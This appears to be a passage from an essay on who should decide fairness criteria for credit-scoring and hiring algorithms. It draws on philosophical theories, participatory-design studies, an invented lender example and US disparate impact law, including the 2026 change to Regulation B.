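Another approach is to ask people before they know which policy would benefit them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game. Participants in groups of four harvested trees from fields of unequal quality, with help from an AI assistant and the promise of a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people in rich fields, or to help the most disadvantaged. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

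The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the worst off were behind the veil than among informed participants. For example, if half of informed participants made that choice, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Version of the game | Participants recruited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 239 | 9.3 |
| Basic game, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
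| Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew that the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect |

The researchers then gave people a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the larger basic study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. But of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil, only 29% kept that choice when they stood to lose by it.

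Caution about risk does not seem to be the main explanation for people's choices behind the veil. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in those choices, while whether people mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. The fairness figure is weaker evidence because people explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying them.

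Participants given neutral labels saw charts of what each principle would do, but no description that mentioned disadvantage. The veil may prompt people to think about fairness only when disadvantage is mentioned, or the mention may have nudged the other participants towards one answer. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Applying this to credit is not straightforward, because the assistant's help always benefited whoever received it, and a loan does not always benefit the borrower. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, although some earlier experiments had found support for mixed ones, which guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total. The later credit studies used a much weaker veil of ignorance. In 2025 and 2026, Luo's teams did not tell participants how the model would rate them, so that a good or bad result would not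 affect their judgement. But participants still knew their age, gender and nationality, and one in the 2026 study said that a past rejection for being an immigrant had shaped their concerns.

### Who gets asked

A lender can most easily consult its customers, all of whom passed its cutoff. If everyone polled judged the invented lender's cutoff purely by their own result, borrowers would support it unanimously, but applicants as a whole would reject it by 1,100 to 900.

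A lender can find the applicants it refused because it has their applications. It cannot tell which of them would have repaid, so it would have to invite people from the whole group, including some whom a loan would have harmed. None of the credit studies selected participants for having been refused a loan. In the 2026 study, 12 of the 18 participants had received a loan and five had no experience of borrowing.

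People who never applied do not appear in the lender's records. Some did not need a loan, while others expected a refusal. The second group may have the most to say about how the lender treats people like them, but reaching them requires a survey of the general population or help from local organisations. Including non-applicants is feasible, since 16 of the 30 people in the 2025 study on features had never applied for a loan, though the study was not designed to find people who had been discouraged from applying.

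Representatives can sometimes speak for affected people who are hard to consult. *WeBuildAI* did not include the people who ate the donated food. They generally knew nothing about how it reached them, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so charity staff spoke for them. Staff know their clients' needs, but they also have their own interests, such as deliveries at convenient times.

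Nobody can consult all future applicants, some of whom are still at school. A lender can repeat the consultation every few years, and people deciding behind a veil of ignorance could be told that they might apply at any time in the next decade. But by the time future applicants can answer for themselves, today's policy will have affected their credit records.

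## Who has the right to settle the disagreement

A lender that consults everyone it can reach will often get conflicting answers, and it can try to work out which one is correct. *Measuring the right thing* argues that a conception of fairness can give a developer a principled reason to choose one metric over another, but it does not try to settle which conception is best. Even if a philosopher settled that, it would not determine who may impose a conception of fairness on people who reject it. Someone who works out the ideal speed limit for a road is not thereby entitled to put up the signs, and a driver who thinks the limit is too low can accept that the council had the right to set it. Likewise, an advocate for group B could believe that the invented lender's single cutoff is fair but deny that a bank may choose it alone.

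### Three children and one flute

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, imagines three children who all want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Nobody disputes these facts. A review of the book in The Independent matches each child to a theory. An egalitarian would give the flute to the child with no other toys, who is the poorest, and a libertarian would leave it with the child who made it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total pleasure, would probably choose the child who can play it. So would Aristotle, who thought the best flutes should go to the best player.

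Sen holds that none of the three claims can be dismissed out of hand, and that a fixed order of priority among them may not convince anyone. Even after a full debate, he says, the decision may be partly arbitrary. In lending, the bank is like Carla because it supplies the money. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying is like Anne, and one without savings is like Bob. Unlike Bob, however, the applicant would have to repay what they received, with interest.

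Łukasz Dominiak denies that the choice is difficult. He argues that the egalitarian and utilitarian answers rest on background assumptions about resources and social life that we would be unwilling to accept, while the libertarian answer does not. His argument has some appeal because giving the flute to Anne or Bob means taking it from Carla, who made it. But Carla's claim also depends on background facts, such as whose wood she used. A bank's claim to its money depends on even more of them, because much of what it lends belongs to depositors, whose deposits the state often insures.

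Sen's position is a form of pluralism, the view that some conceptions of fairness are mistaken but more than one survives criticism. People often confuse pluralism with relativism, according to which fairness is always relative to the outlook of a person or a society, so no outlook can be mistaken. Sen expects reasoned debate to condemn slavery and the subjugation of women, but perhaps not to determine whether a top tax rate of 40% is more just than one of 41%.

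Similarly, people may never settle by argument whether the invented lender should make 480 or 539 loans in B. But they can show that a lender would be wrong to refuse all 1,000 people in B, including the 300 with a 90% chance of repaying. That lender would give up 150 units of profit, and merit, need and equality are all reasons against its refusal. Under Nozick's theory, it would have the right to refuse them, but that right would not make the refusal fair.

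The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real* takes Sen to mean that each child's theory is right because each can withstand impartial scrutiny. His talk supports only the weaker claim that several principles may survive such scrutiny. Surviving it does not prove a principle right, just as two accounts of a burglary can both fit all the evidence although at most one is true.

### Why careful people still disagree

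In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls listed reasons why people who think clearly and argue in good faith may still disagree, which he called the burdens of judgement. The evidence may be complicated and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently, and the concepts they use may be vague in hard cases. Their life experience also affects their judgement, and no set of institutions can make room for every value.

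Most of these burdens apply to the lender's cutoff. A loan starts to help the borrower at 31% under one estimate of the harm from a default, and at about 67% under another. "Merit" might or might not include having savings. A debt adviser who has watched clients lose their homes will probably weigh a default more heavily than someone six banks have refused.

Other disagreements come from prejudice, self-interest or avoidable confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars of algorithmic fairness often talk past one another because they have not said what they think fairness requires.

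Rawls used the burdens of judgement mainly to explain why free people hold different religious and moral outlooks, and he hoped they could still share a conception of justice. Wong (2020) points out in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that such an agreement would be too general to settle detailed questions. Even people who accepted both of Rawls's principles could disagree about a cutoff, as do the writers who have applied those principles to models.

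### The firm and its experts

A lender has an obvious claim to choose its own model. It loses 4 units whenever a borrower defaults, while the people who urge it to take more risks usually lose nothing. It also knows its business, and if it refuses reliable applicants, a competitor can profit by lending to them.

However, a lender's decisions can hurt applicants too, both those who are refused but would have repaid and those who borrow and then default. A lender also has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its own profits are fair, and competition protects applicants only if other lenders use different criteria. A defender of the firm can accept all this and still claim discretion within limits, just as a restaurant owner chooses the menu but not the hygiene rules. I find that answer convincing, but it leaves open who sets the limits.

 

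One candidate is a panel of experts. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reports the philosopher Holm's view that accuracy and fairness fully explain what makes algorithms used in referral decisions legitimate, and that accuracy matters more. If only results matter, authority should go to whoever gets the best results, which favors experts because they know what each metric does. In one of Luo and colleagues' studies, a participant without expert training wrote a criterion that the study's fictional lender could meet without losing money only by making no loans.

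But one needs a standard to say which results are best. A statistician can calculate that demographic parity with 600 loans in each group would cost the lender 150 units and give loans to 300 more people in group B, but not whether those loans are worth the cost. Wong criticises what he calls the technical view, in which researchers start from an agreed idea of fairness and build it into an algorithm. He argues that no such agreement exists and that the technical view discourages people from questioning the idea they started with.

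Moral philosophers on the panel would know the arguments better than most people, but they disagree with one another too, so whoever picked them would largely pick the answer. Experts have a stronger claim to say what a policy will do, or which demands cannot be met together, than to choose among the feasible policies.

### The applicants and the public

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone significantly affected by a decision should take part in making it, directly or through representatives. Wong applies this principle to people subject to high-stakes algorithms. He also draws on the argument that imposing a significant risk on people without their consent is wrong, other things being equal.

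Wielinga and Buijsman base their case for applicants on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination. She holds that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions in which they act and they have no comparable influence in return. A cutoff can determine whether an applicant can start a business or move closer to work, and the applicant usually has no influence over it. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that people should have a voice in how AI systems are developed and used, even when listening to them does not improve the results.

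Wielinga and Buijsman cite evidence that people care about how decisions are made. In an experiment on dividing goods within a group, Lee and colleagues found that explaining an algorithm's rules did not make it seem fairer to participants. Letting the group discuss and change the division did, although 80% of groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have just discovered that there was no better division. The experiment also measured only perceived fairness, which a skilful bank could increase by giving applicants a sense of influence without any real influence.

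Being affected by a decision does not always give a person a right to help make it. In Nozick's example, four men propose to a woman. Her choice matters greatly to them, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Requiring every applicant's consent would also give each applicant a veto, and the invented lender's 2,000 applicants have opposing interests.

Some theorists would give an equal vote only to people whom a decision coerces. Applicants can go without a lender's loan, but citizens must obey the law. This difference is smaller when every lender uses the same model and the applicant needs somewhere to live. Applicants have a good claim to a hearing and an answer, but a much weaker claim to a veto.

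The public can decide through its elected institutions. A law binds every lender, so none can gain an advantage by ignoring it, and citizens who lose the vote can campaign to change the law. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation organised by private actors cannot substitute for democratic politics. A bank can learn something about people's views by holding a workshop with 18 of them, but this does not give it a public mandate.

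A majority may have little sympathy for people with bad credit, and legislation is slow. Wong adds that discrimination laws cover familiar features such as race and gender, while an algorithm can disadvantage people because of patterns no legislator has thought of. Defenders of democracy can answer that constitutional rights restrain majorities, and that a legislature can set minimum standards and leave the details to a regulator. The public therefore has a stronger claim to set the limits within which lenders choose than to set the exact cutoff.

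### The greatest complaint

Another view gives special weight to the person with the strongest complaint. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. This approach involves comparing individuals' objections one at a time, without adding up small benefits to many people.

We can test this on the invented lender, using the same values as before: +10 for a borrower who repays, −5 for one who defaults and −1 for a refused applicant who would have repaid. The size of an applicant's complaint about a refusal is the difference between their expected value with the loan and without it.

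| Chance of repaying | Expected value of a loan | Expected value of a refusal | Complaint if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | −0.9 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 5.5 | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

Under the single cutoff of 80%, the people with the greatest complaint are the 600 who have a 70% chance of repaying, 300 in each group. Parity with 600 loans in each group removes the complaint only for those in B. A cutoff of 70% for everyone removes it for both groups and reduces profit from 450 units to 150. If the lender has thousands of shareholders, each of them loses little. Also lending to people with a 40% chance of repaying would produce a loss of 850 units, and the lender couldn't lend to anyone if it went bankrupt.

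The result depends on whether one measures complaints before or after people know how their loans turned out. By Liu and colleagues' figures, an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying can expect a loan to raise their credit score by 52.5 points, so they have no complaint before the loan. Afterwards, one such borrower in ten has defaulted and lost 150 points, more than any of the other nine gained. If that borrower's complaint always prevailed, no one could lend. It makes more sense to measure complaints beforehand, at least when applicants understand the risk and choose to take it.

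Having the greatest complaint also does not give someone the right to decide. A court hears an injured person but does not let that person write the judgment. Supporters of the worst off can reply that comfortable people tend to underestimate such complaints. That is a good reason to guarantee disadvantaged groups a place in the discussion, as Young proposed, but not to let them settle the disagreement alone.

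### Different goods, different criteria

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that no single principle governs the distribution of every good. In his view, members of a society share an understanding of what each good is for, and that understanding determines who should receive it. Medical care should go to the sick, for example, and public office to the qualified. Injustice arises when people use an advantage in one good to acquire unrelated goods, as when the rich buy political power.

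On Walzer's view, credit and jobs may need different criteria. An employer should choose candidates for qualities that bear on the work. A loan for a holiday is close to an ordinary product, which a lender may sell for a profit. A loan for a first home or a degree is harder to classify, because people may need it to take a full part in society. Walzer's approach also explains why it is troubling when employers screen candidates by credit score. Someone who fell behind on bills while unemployed could be denied the job they need to pay those bills.

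Walzer's approach works best where people share an understanding of the good being distributed, as they mostly do with a surgeon's post, but they disagree about what a mortgage is for. A shared understanding can also be oppressive, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that Walzer's theory would leave a society's critics with nothing to appeal to beyond its own traditions. Walzer thought that when people disagree about what a good means, a just society should give them ways to express the disagreement and institutions to adjudicate it, so his approach also needs a procedure for mortgages.

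### Reasons that everyone could accept

Rawls's answer to lasting disagreement was public reason. He held that citizens and officials who decide fundamental political questions should justify their decisions with considerations that others can accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy. Wong notes that Binns has extended this ideal to algorithms.

Public reason applies to both the facts and the values behind the invented lender's decisions. The lender can explain that a loan at 25% interest loses money on average when the chance of repaying is below 80%. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see why a business would avoid losses. The lender could not defend a cutoff by citing its founder's religious beliefs. An unexplained correlation is a harder case, because reasonable people disagree about whether it is a good enough reason to refuse someone. Applicants have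 to meet the same standard, so if the lender stopped favouring members of one church, a member could not demand the privilege back.

Public reason excludes some justifications but does not select a policy. Profit is a public reason for the single cutoff, and so is correcting the effects of past discrimination for making 600 loans in each group. The test is whether everyone could reasonably accept a rule, not whether the rule fits the values a society shares, which critics worry may contain its prejudices. The old rule that a wife needed her husband's signature to borrow fails this test because married women had good reason to reject it.

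Rawls did not design public reason for the internal decisions of private firms, so applying it to a small lender with many competitors is a substantial extension. Applying it to a company whose scores most lenders use is easier to justify, since that company's decisions affect people almost as widely as a law does.

### Four conditions for one cutoff

Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem in health care. No country can pay for every treatment, and there is no agreed principle for choosing which ones to leave out. Daniels and Sabin asked when a patient has reason to accept a refusal as legitimate, even if the patient thinks it is mistaken. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, is a set of four conditions on how decision makers set limits. Wong adapts the conditions to algorithms, and we can apply them to the invented lender's cutoff of 80%.

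*Publicity* requires the lender to publish its decision and the reasons for it. Wong adds that the lender must explain the consequences in plain language, including who gains and who loses. It would have to disclose that it accepts 60% of A and 30% of B, and that it refuses 370 people in B who would have repaid. However, a firm might lack data on its applicants' groups, or be barred from holding it. Publication also may not be enough. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that common ways of explaining government algorithms create new relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. An applicant who learns that another £3,000 of income would have secured the loan still does not know whether the rule is justified.

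*Relevance* requires the lender to give only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they were looking for terms they could all justify to one another. "We would lose half a unit on each loan to people at 70%" passes this test, while "other banks do the same" does not. Critics object that Daniels and Sabin never properly defined "fair-minded". Wong favours Gabriele Badano's replacement, under which decision makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they would judge each option by how acceptable it is to the people who find it least acceptable, and choose the option that does best. This would push the lender towards lowering its cutoff to 70%.

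*Appeal and revision* gives people a way to challenge decisions and requires the lender to reconsider its policy in light of new evidence or arguments. An applicant who missed payments while in hospital could ask for an exception, and an advocate for B could challenge the cutoff itself. Suppose the scores are out of date and people scored at 70% would now repay 82% of the time. The lender would earn an average of 0.1 units on each loan to them, but while it refused them all, it would never find out, and appeals could not correct the mistake. It could learn by lending to 60 of the 600, chosen at random, with an expected loss of 30 units if the old scores were right.

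*Enforcement* means that a public body makes sure the lender meets the other three conditions, though it need not pick the cutoff itself. Without enforcement, a lender that published its refusal rates might lose customers to one that kept them secret.

Wong contrasts this process with a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who asked members of the public to vote on which features an algorithm could fairly use. He objects that a vote only counts preferences, whereas exchanging reasons shows respect for people's views and lets them learn from one another. But in the negotiations that Luo and colleagues recorded, all the members of one team explained their preferences and none changed their mind. Exchanging reasons may make a decision more legitimate without producing agreement.

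*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns the use of AI in public spaces, treats pluralism as a procedure. It aims to specify when decision makers may combine people's judgements into one measure, when they may not, and what else they must do while disagreement persists. It takes disagreement as a sign that people need to deliberate and that the system should decide less. The invented lender might let its model accept applicants at 90% and refuse those at 40%, but open to debate its policy for the 600 people at 70%. The idea transfers imperfectly to lending, because loans are separate and not shared like a public square, but it is still a useful alternative to deciding every case by one metric.

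### Whether procedures are neutral

These procedures, meant to help people who hold different conceptions of fairness, may themselves assume one. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* argues that even an impartial rule is not neutral. An automated speeding fine treats every driver alike, even one rushing to visit a sick relative in hospital. An employer that ignores gender and ethnicity will often rely on merit instead, which may favour people who had better chances to develop their talents.

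Accountability for reasonableness is not neutral either. It requires a lender to justify its cutoff to the people it refuses, but a follower of Nozick denies that the lender owes them any justification. It also favours people who are good at arguing. Wong acknowledges this risk and suggests making room for other forms of communication, such as personal stories. And if people disagree about which procedure to use, they may need another procedure to choose one, and so on without end.

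No arrangement escapes this objection. Letting the lender decide alone adopts the view of Nozick's followers, and letting experts decide adopts the view that only results matter. The procedures assume that people are equals who owe one another reasons, which is a smaller assumption than a complete theory of who deserves credit. An egalitarian and a believer in merit can both accept that assumption and still disagree about the cutoff. The regress also stops in practice, because countries already have legislatures and courts with some authority to decide how the argument will proceed. That authority is open to challenge, but nobody has to establish it anew each time a bank updates its model.

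### The case against democratizing AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the case for such participation is weak, because nothing about AI requires this kind of legitimation. He also argues that it duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

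The objection about legitimation is stronger for credit than for some other uses of AI. Himmelreich accepts that institutions that pervasively affect people's lives need democratic legitimation, but argues that the power belongs to the institution and not to its software. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not have their present influence without algorithms. But banks were refusing loans long before they had computers. If their power over applicants needs democratic control, that is true whether a model or a manager makes the decision.

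The objection about duplication has some force too, since lenders and employers already have regulators. But a legislature cannot foresee every model, and even with a general law in place, people may not learn what a particular cutoff does until someone asks the lender to account for it.

Participation also takes time, money and contacts, which marginalised people tend to lack. An open meeting about the lender's cutoff might attract retired bankers but miss people with two jobs. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants and finding other ways to learn the needs of people who cannot take part effectively. They also warn that a firm may exploit disadvantaged people by using their knowledge to launch its product more smoothly while giving them little in return. *Power to the People?* similarly warns that participation can become a way to co-opt critics. Payment helps people take part,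 but they may still have no influence on the decision.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) examine eight sceptical arguments about democratizing AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They accept that it may have drawbacks, and argue only against dismissing it too soon.

Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, which is close to Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition. A well-funded regulator that answers to the public could check thousands of cutoffs, which no citizens' panel has time to do. Wielinga and Buijsman would still want the regulator to hear from the groups the cutoffs harm, because an elected government can approve a system without listening to those groups. For most lenders, a regulator required to consult them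 looks more workable than a separate vote on every model.

### When the decision maker is unsure

Whoever has the authority to choose may not know which conception of fairness is correct. A regulator might be 60% confident in a merit theory, under which the lender should keep its single cutoff, and 40% confident in an equality theory, under which it should close the gap in acceptance rates. The simplest rule, following the more probable theory, ignores the stakes, since keeping the cutoff might be a grave injustice under the equality theory while closing the gap would be a minor mistake under the merit theory.

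In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, where the moral theories allow it. A person would multiply each option's value under each theory by their confidence in that theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

The invented lender shows how much then depends on comparing the theories. Starting from the single cutoff, each extra loan in B to someone with a 70% chance of repaying costs 0.5 units of profit and narrows the gap in acceptance rates by 0.1 percentage points. Let c be the number of units of profit that matter as much under the merit theory as one point of the gap matters under the equality theory. The expected value of an extra loan is

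0.4 × 0.1 × c − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.04c − 0.3

which is positive when c is above 7.5. If c is 7, the regulator should leave the cutoff alone, and if c is 8, it should require all 300 extra loans. Neither theory supplies a value for c, because on the merit theory the gap is not a wrong at all, and the equality theory does not measure injustice in profit. A small change in a number that nobody knows how to estimate moves the policy from one extreme to the other.

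Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored compromise as an alternative, in which imaginary representatives of the theories bargain with each other. One standard solution multiplies the representatives' gains over what each would get without a deal, after raising each gain to the power of the regulator's confidence in that theory. Suppose that if talks fail, each theory gets its worst result. With x extra loans in B, the regulator would maximise

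(300 − x)^0.6 × x^0.4

The answer is 120 extra loans. The lender would make 420 loans in B and earn 390 units, and the gap would fall from 30 points to 18. The regulator no longer needs a value for c, because measuring either theory's gains in larger or smaller units doesn't change the answer.

Neither theory recommends 420 loans. The lender would also have to choose 120 of 300 people with the same score, perhaps by lottery. The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the single cutoff then stays in place, the representative of merit has nothing to gain from a deal, and B gets no extra loans.

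Negotiations between real people have the same weakness. A lender that is certain of its view may still have reason to compromise out of respect for those who disagree. But if refusing to agree lets it keep its cutoff, applicants depend on its goodwill unless someone else can change what happens when talks fail.

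## What the law settles in credit and hiring

Courts and legislatures can give applicants the right to sue, so that they no longer depend on the lender's goodwill when talks fail. American law offers two main grounds for a claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant argues that a firm treated them worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. In a disparate impact claim, the applicant argues that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The two claims rest on different conceptions of fairness, and in 2026 the federal government removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit.

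### Equal treatment and unnecessary barriers

The ban on disparate treatment requires something close to formal equality of opportunity. A firm that ignores race when it judges applicants will usually comply, even if the results are very unequal.

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, in North Carolina, used high-school diplomas and general aptitude tests to select people for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white candidates, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate. It held that employers had to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" that discriminated by race.

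Some people defend this doctrine as a way to catch firms that hide their motives. Others defend it because they think it is wrong to impose a useless requirement that mostly excludes members of a disadvantaged group, whatever the firm's motive. The second defence is closer to fair equality of opportunity, but the doctrine requires much less than Rawls did. The engineering firm that hired 30 people from professional families and 10 from working-class families could probably keep its test, even if class were a protected feature, because the test measured the work itself.

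### Three steps and a rule of thumb

A disparate impact case has three steps. The complainant first shows that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity. The firm must then justify the practice, which in employment means showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the firm succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

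Suppose groups A and B are racial groups and someone in B sues the invented lender over its cutoff of 80%. The lender accepts 60% of A and 30% of B, and that gap is enough for the first step. The lender can answer that it loses money on anyone below 80%. The complainant then needs an alternative, but a cutoff of 70% for everyone would reduce profit from 450 units to 150. The lender can therefore argue that the lower cutoff does not serve the same need, and it would probably win.

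A lender with a cruder model might lose the case. For example, its model might ignore rent payments and therefore miss 100 of the 300 people in B who have a 90% chance of repaying. The lender would then make 800 loans, earn 400 units and accept only 20% of B. If rent records cost less than 50 units, using them would raise both its profit and B's acceptance rate, so it would struggle to defend the old model.

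To check for adverse impact, American employers often use the four-fifths ratio, which federal agencies set out in guidelines in 1978. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The ratio is a rule of thumb and does not define what is legal. An employer that hires two of four men and one of four women has a ratio of 0.5 but may have done nothing wrong, since hiring one more woman would erase the difference. If an employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, its ratio is 0.84, but it may still have to justify its test because chance could hardly explain a gap of 800 people.

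The lender also can't fix its ratio by giving B a lower cutoff. Its four-fifths policy accepts 180 people in B with a 70% chance of repaying and refuses everyone in A with the same chance, which is disparate treatment of the people in A. Of the five earlier policies, only the single cutoff avoids this problem. Similarly, Congress expressly barred employers in 1991 from using different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex.

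The two doctrines can therefore conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. An employer takes less legal risk if it compares several tests before anyone sits them and, among those that predict performance equally well, chooses the one with the smallest disparity.

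### How the credit rule changed

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B to implement the Act. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Bureau soon applied this policy to its own supervision. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes the Bureau as saying that it had closed the parts of open investigations that relied on disparate impact and terminated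 orders that relied on it.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, then deleted the effects test from the regulation and stated that the Act does not provide for one. A lender can still be liable for a neutral criterion that serves as a proxy for a protected feature, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

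If an executive tells engineers to use postcodes in a credit model to keep out Black applicants, the lender has broken the law. If the model instead comes to rely on postcodes in training because they predict default, and this has the same effect, the lender has not broken the law as the Bureau reads it. The case is harder if the lender discovers the effect and keeps the postcodes because they are profitable. In a 1979 case about constitutional equal protection, the Supreme Court held that knowing about an effect is different from acting to bring it about. If courts apply the same idea to credit, this lender probably has not broken the law either.

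About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. The Bureau adopted it unchanged and replied that "policy cannot override the law". Comments are not votes, and many people would deny that an agency may rewrite a statute because the public dislikes it, but the reply holds only if the Bureau read the statute correctly.

### The argument over the words of the Act

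The Bureau's case begins with other laws, in which the Supreme Court has looked for words about an action's consequences rather than the actor's state of mind. The main employment statute forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics. The Bureau finds nothing about consequences in the credit statute's wording, and points out that the Board relied only on the Act's legislative history when it adopted the effects test.

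Critics answer that "on the basis of" does refer to effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe the barriers employers had to remove, and argues that Congress modelled the credit law on that decision. The Bureau replies that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" without apparent distinction. This reply is convincing because a phrase that fits both kinds of discrimination cannot show which kind Congress meant.

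The critics have a better argument from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans and similar transactions makes it unlawful "to discriminate against any person" because of race. The section does not mention consequences either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it allows disparate impact claims. The Bureau explains this by pointing to an exemption in the same section that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. The exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and the credit law has nothing like it. But the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after writing the section, which makes it weaker evidence of what the original words meant.

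Both sides also appeal to what Congress did. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The Bureau responds that Congress enacts statutes, not committee reports, and that a failure to amend a law is poor evidence of approval. By the Bureau's count, only four federal appeals courts had addressed whether the effects test applied, and two of those had merely assumed that it did.

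The weight the report deserves depends on a wider dispute about how to read statutes. A judge who relies mainly on the text will probably side with the Bureau, while one who gives more weight to purpose and history has good reason to side with the critics. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

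### What the effects test did to lenders

The Bureau also argued that disparate impact liability leads lenders to do what the Act forbids. A lender that fears a lawsuit will study its results by race and may adjust its policies until the results look balanced. The invented lender could be tempted to do this, since the quickest way to raise its ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 is to lower the cutoff for B.

Opponents replied that the effects test never required lenders to achieve particular results, and that credit is not zero-sum. The point about credit holds for the invented lender only if it has enough capital to make 300 extra loans in B without making fewer in A. The point about results is stronger, because the third step requires only an alternative that serves the business as well. A lender can use data on race to choose between two models, neither of which uses race to judge applicants.

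One industry group told the Bureau that lenders already have every incentive to find policies that unnecessarily stop them making good loans. This is true of the lender that was losing 50 units by overlooking rent payments. But if two models each earn 450 units and one accepts more people in B, profit gives the lender no reason to prefer that model, or even to look for it. The effects test gave lenders a reason, and in cases like this it could help applicants with almost no loss to anyone.

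### Credit programmes for disadvantaged groups

The Act has long let lenders run special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise have trouble borrowing. Under the old regulation, a bank could write a plan for a group it would probably refuse, or offer worse terms, under its usual standards, and could limit the programme to, for example, Black or female applicants. This was the main exception to the ban on disparate treatment, and the invented lender might have used such a programme to lend to the 300 people in B with a 70% chance of repaying.

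Under the CFPB's new rule, a for-profit lender may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit programme. It may use another protected feature, such as religion, only if it has evidence that, without the programme, that feature would keep each borrower from getting the credit. This comes close to requiring the lender to prove that it would otherwise discriminate. Programmes that are run by non-profit organisations or expressly authorised by law are exempt from both restrictions. A state could therefore still create a programme for B, but the invented lender could not create one on its own initiative to help a racial group.

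Federal and state officials now press lenders in opposite directions. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development is investigating Wells Fargo programmes that aim to increase home ownership among households of colour. California has joined other states in a letter to the bank opposing the investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026).

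### What the lawsuits can change

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two fair lending consultancies sued over the new rule in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

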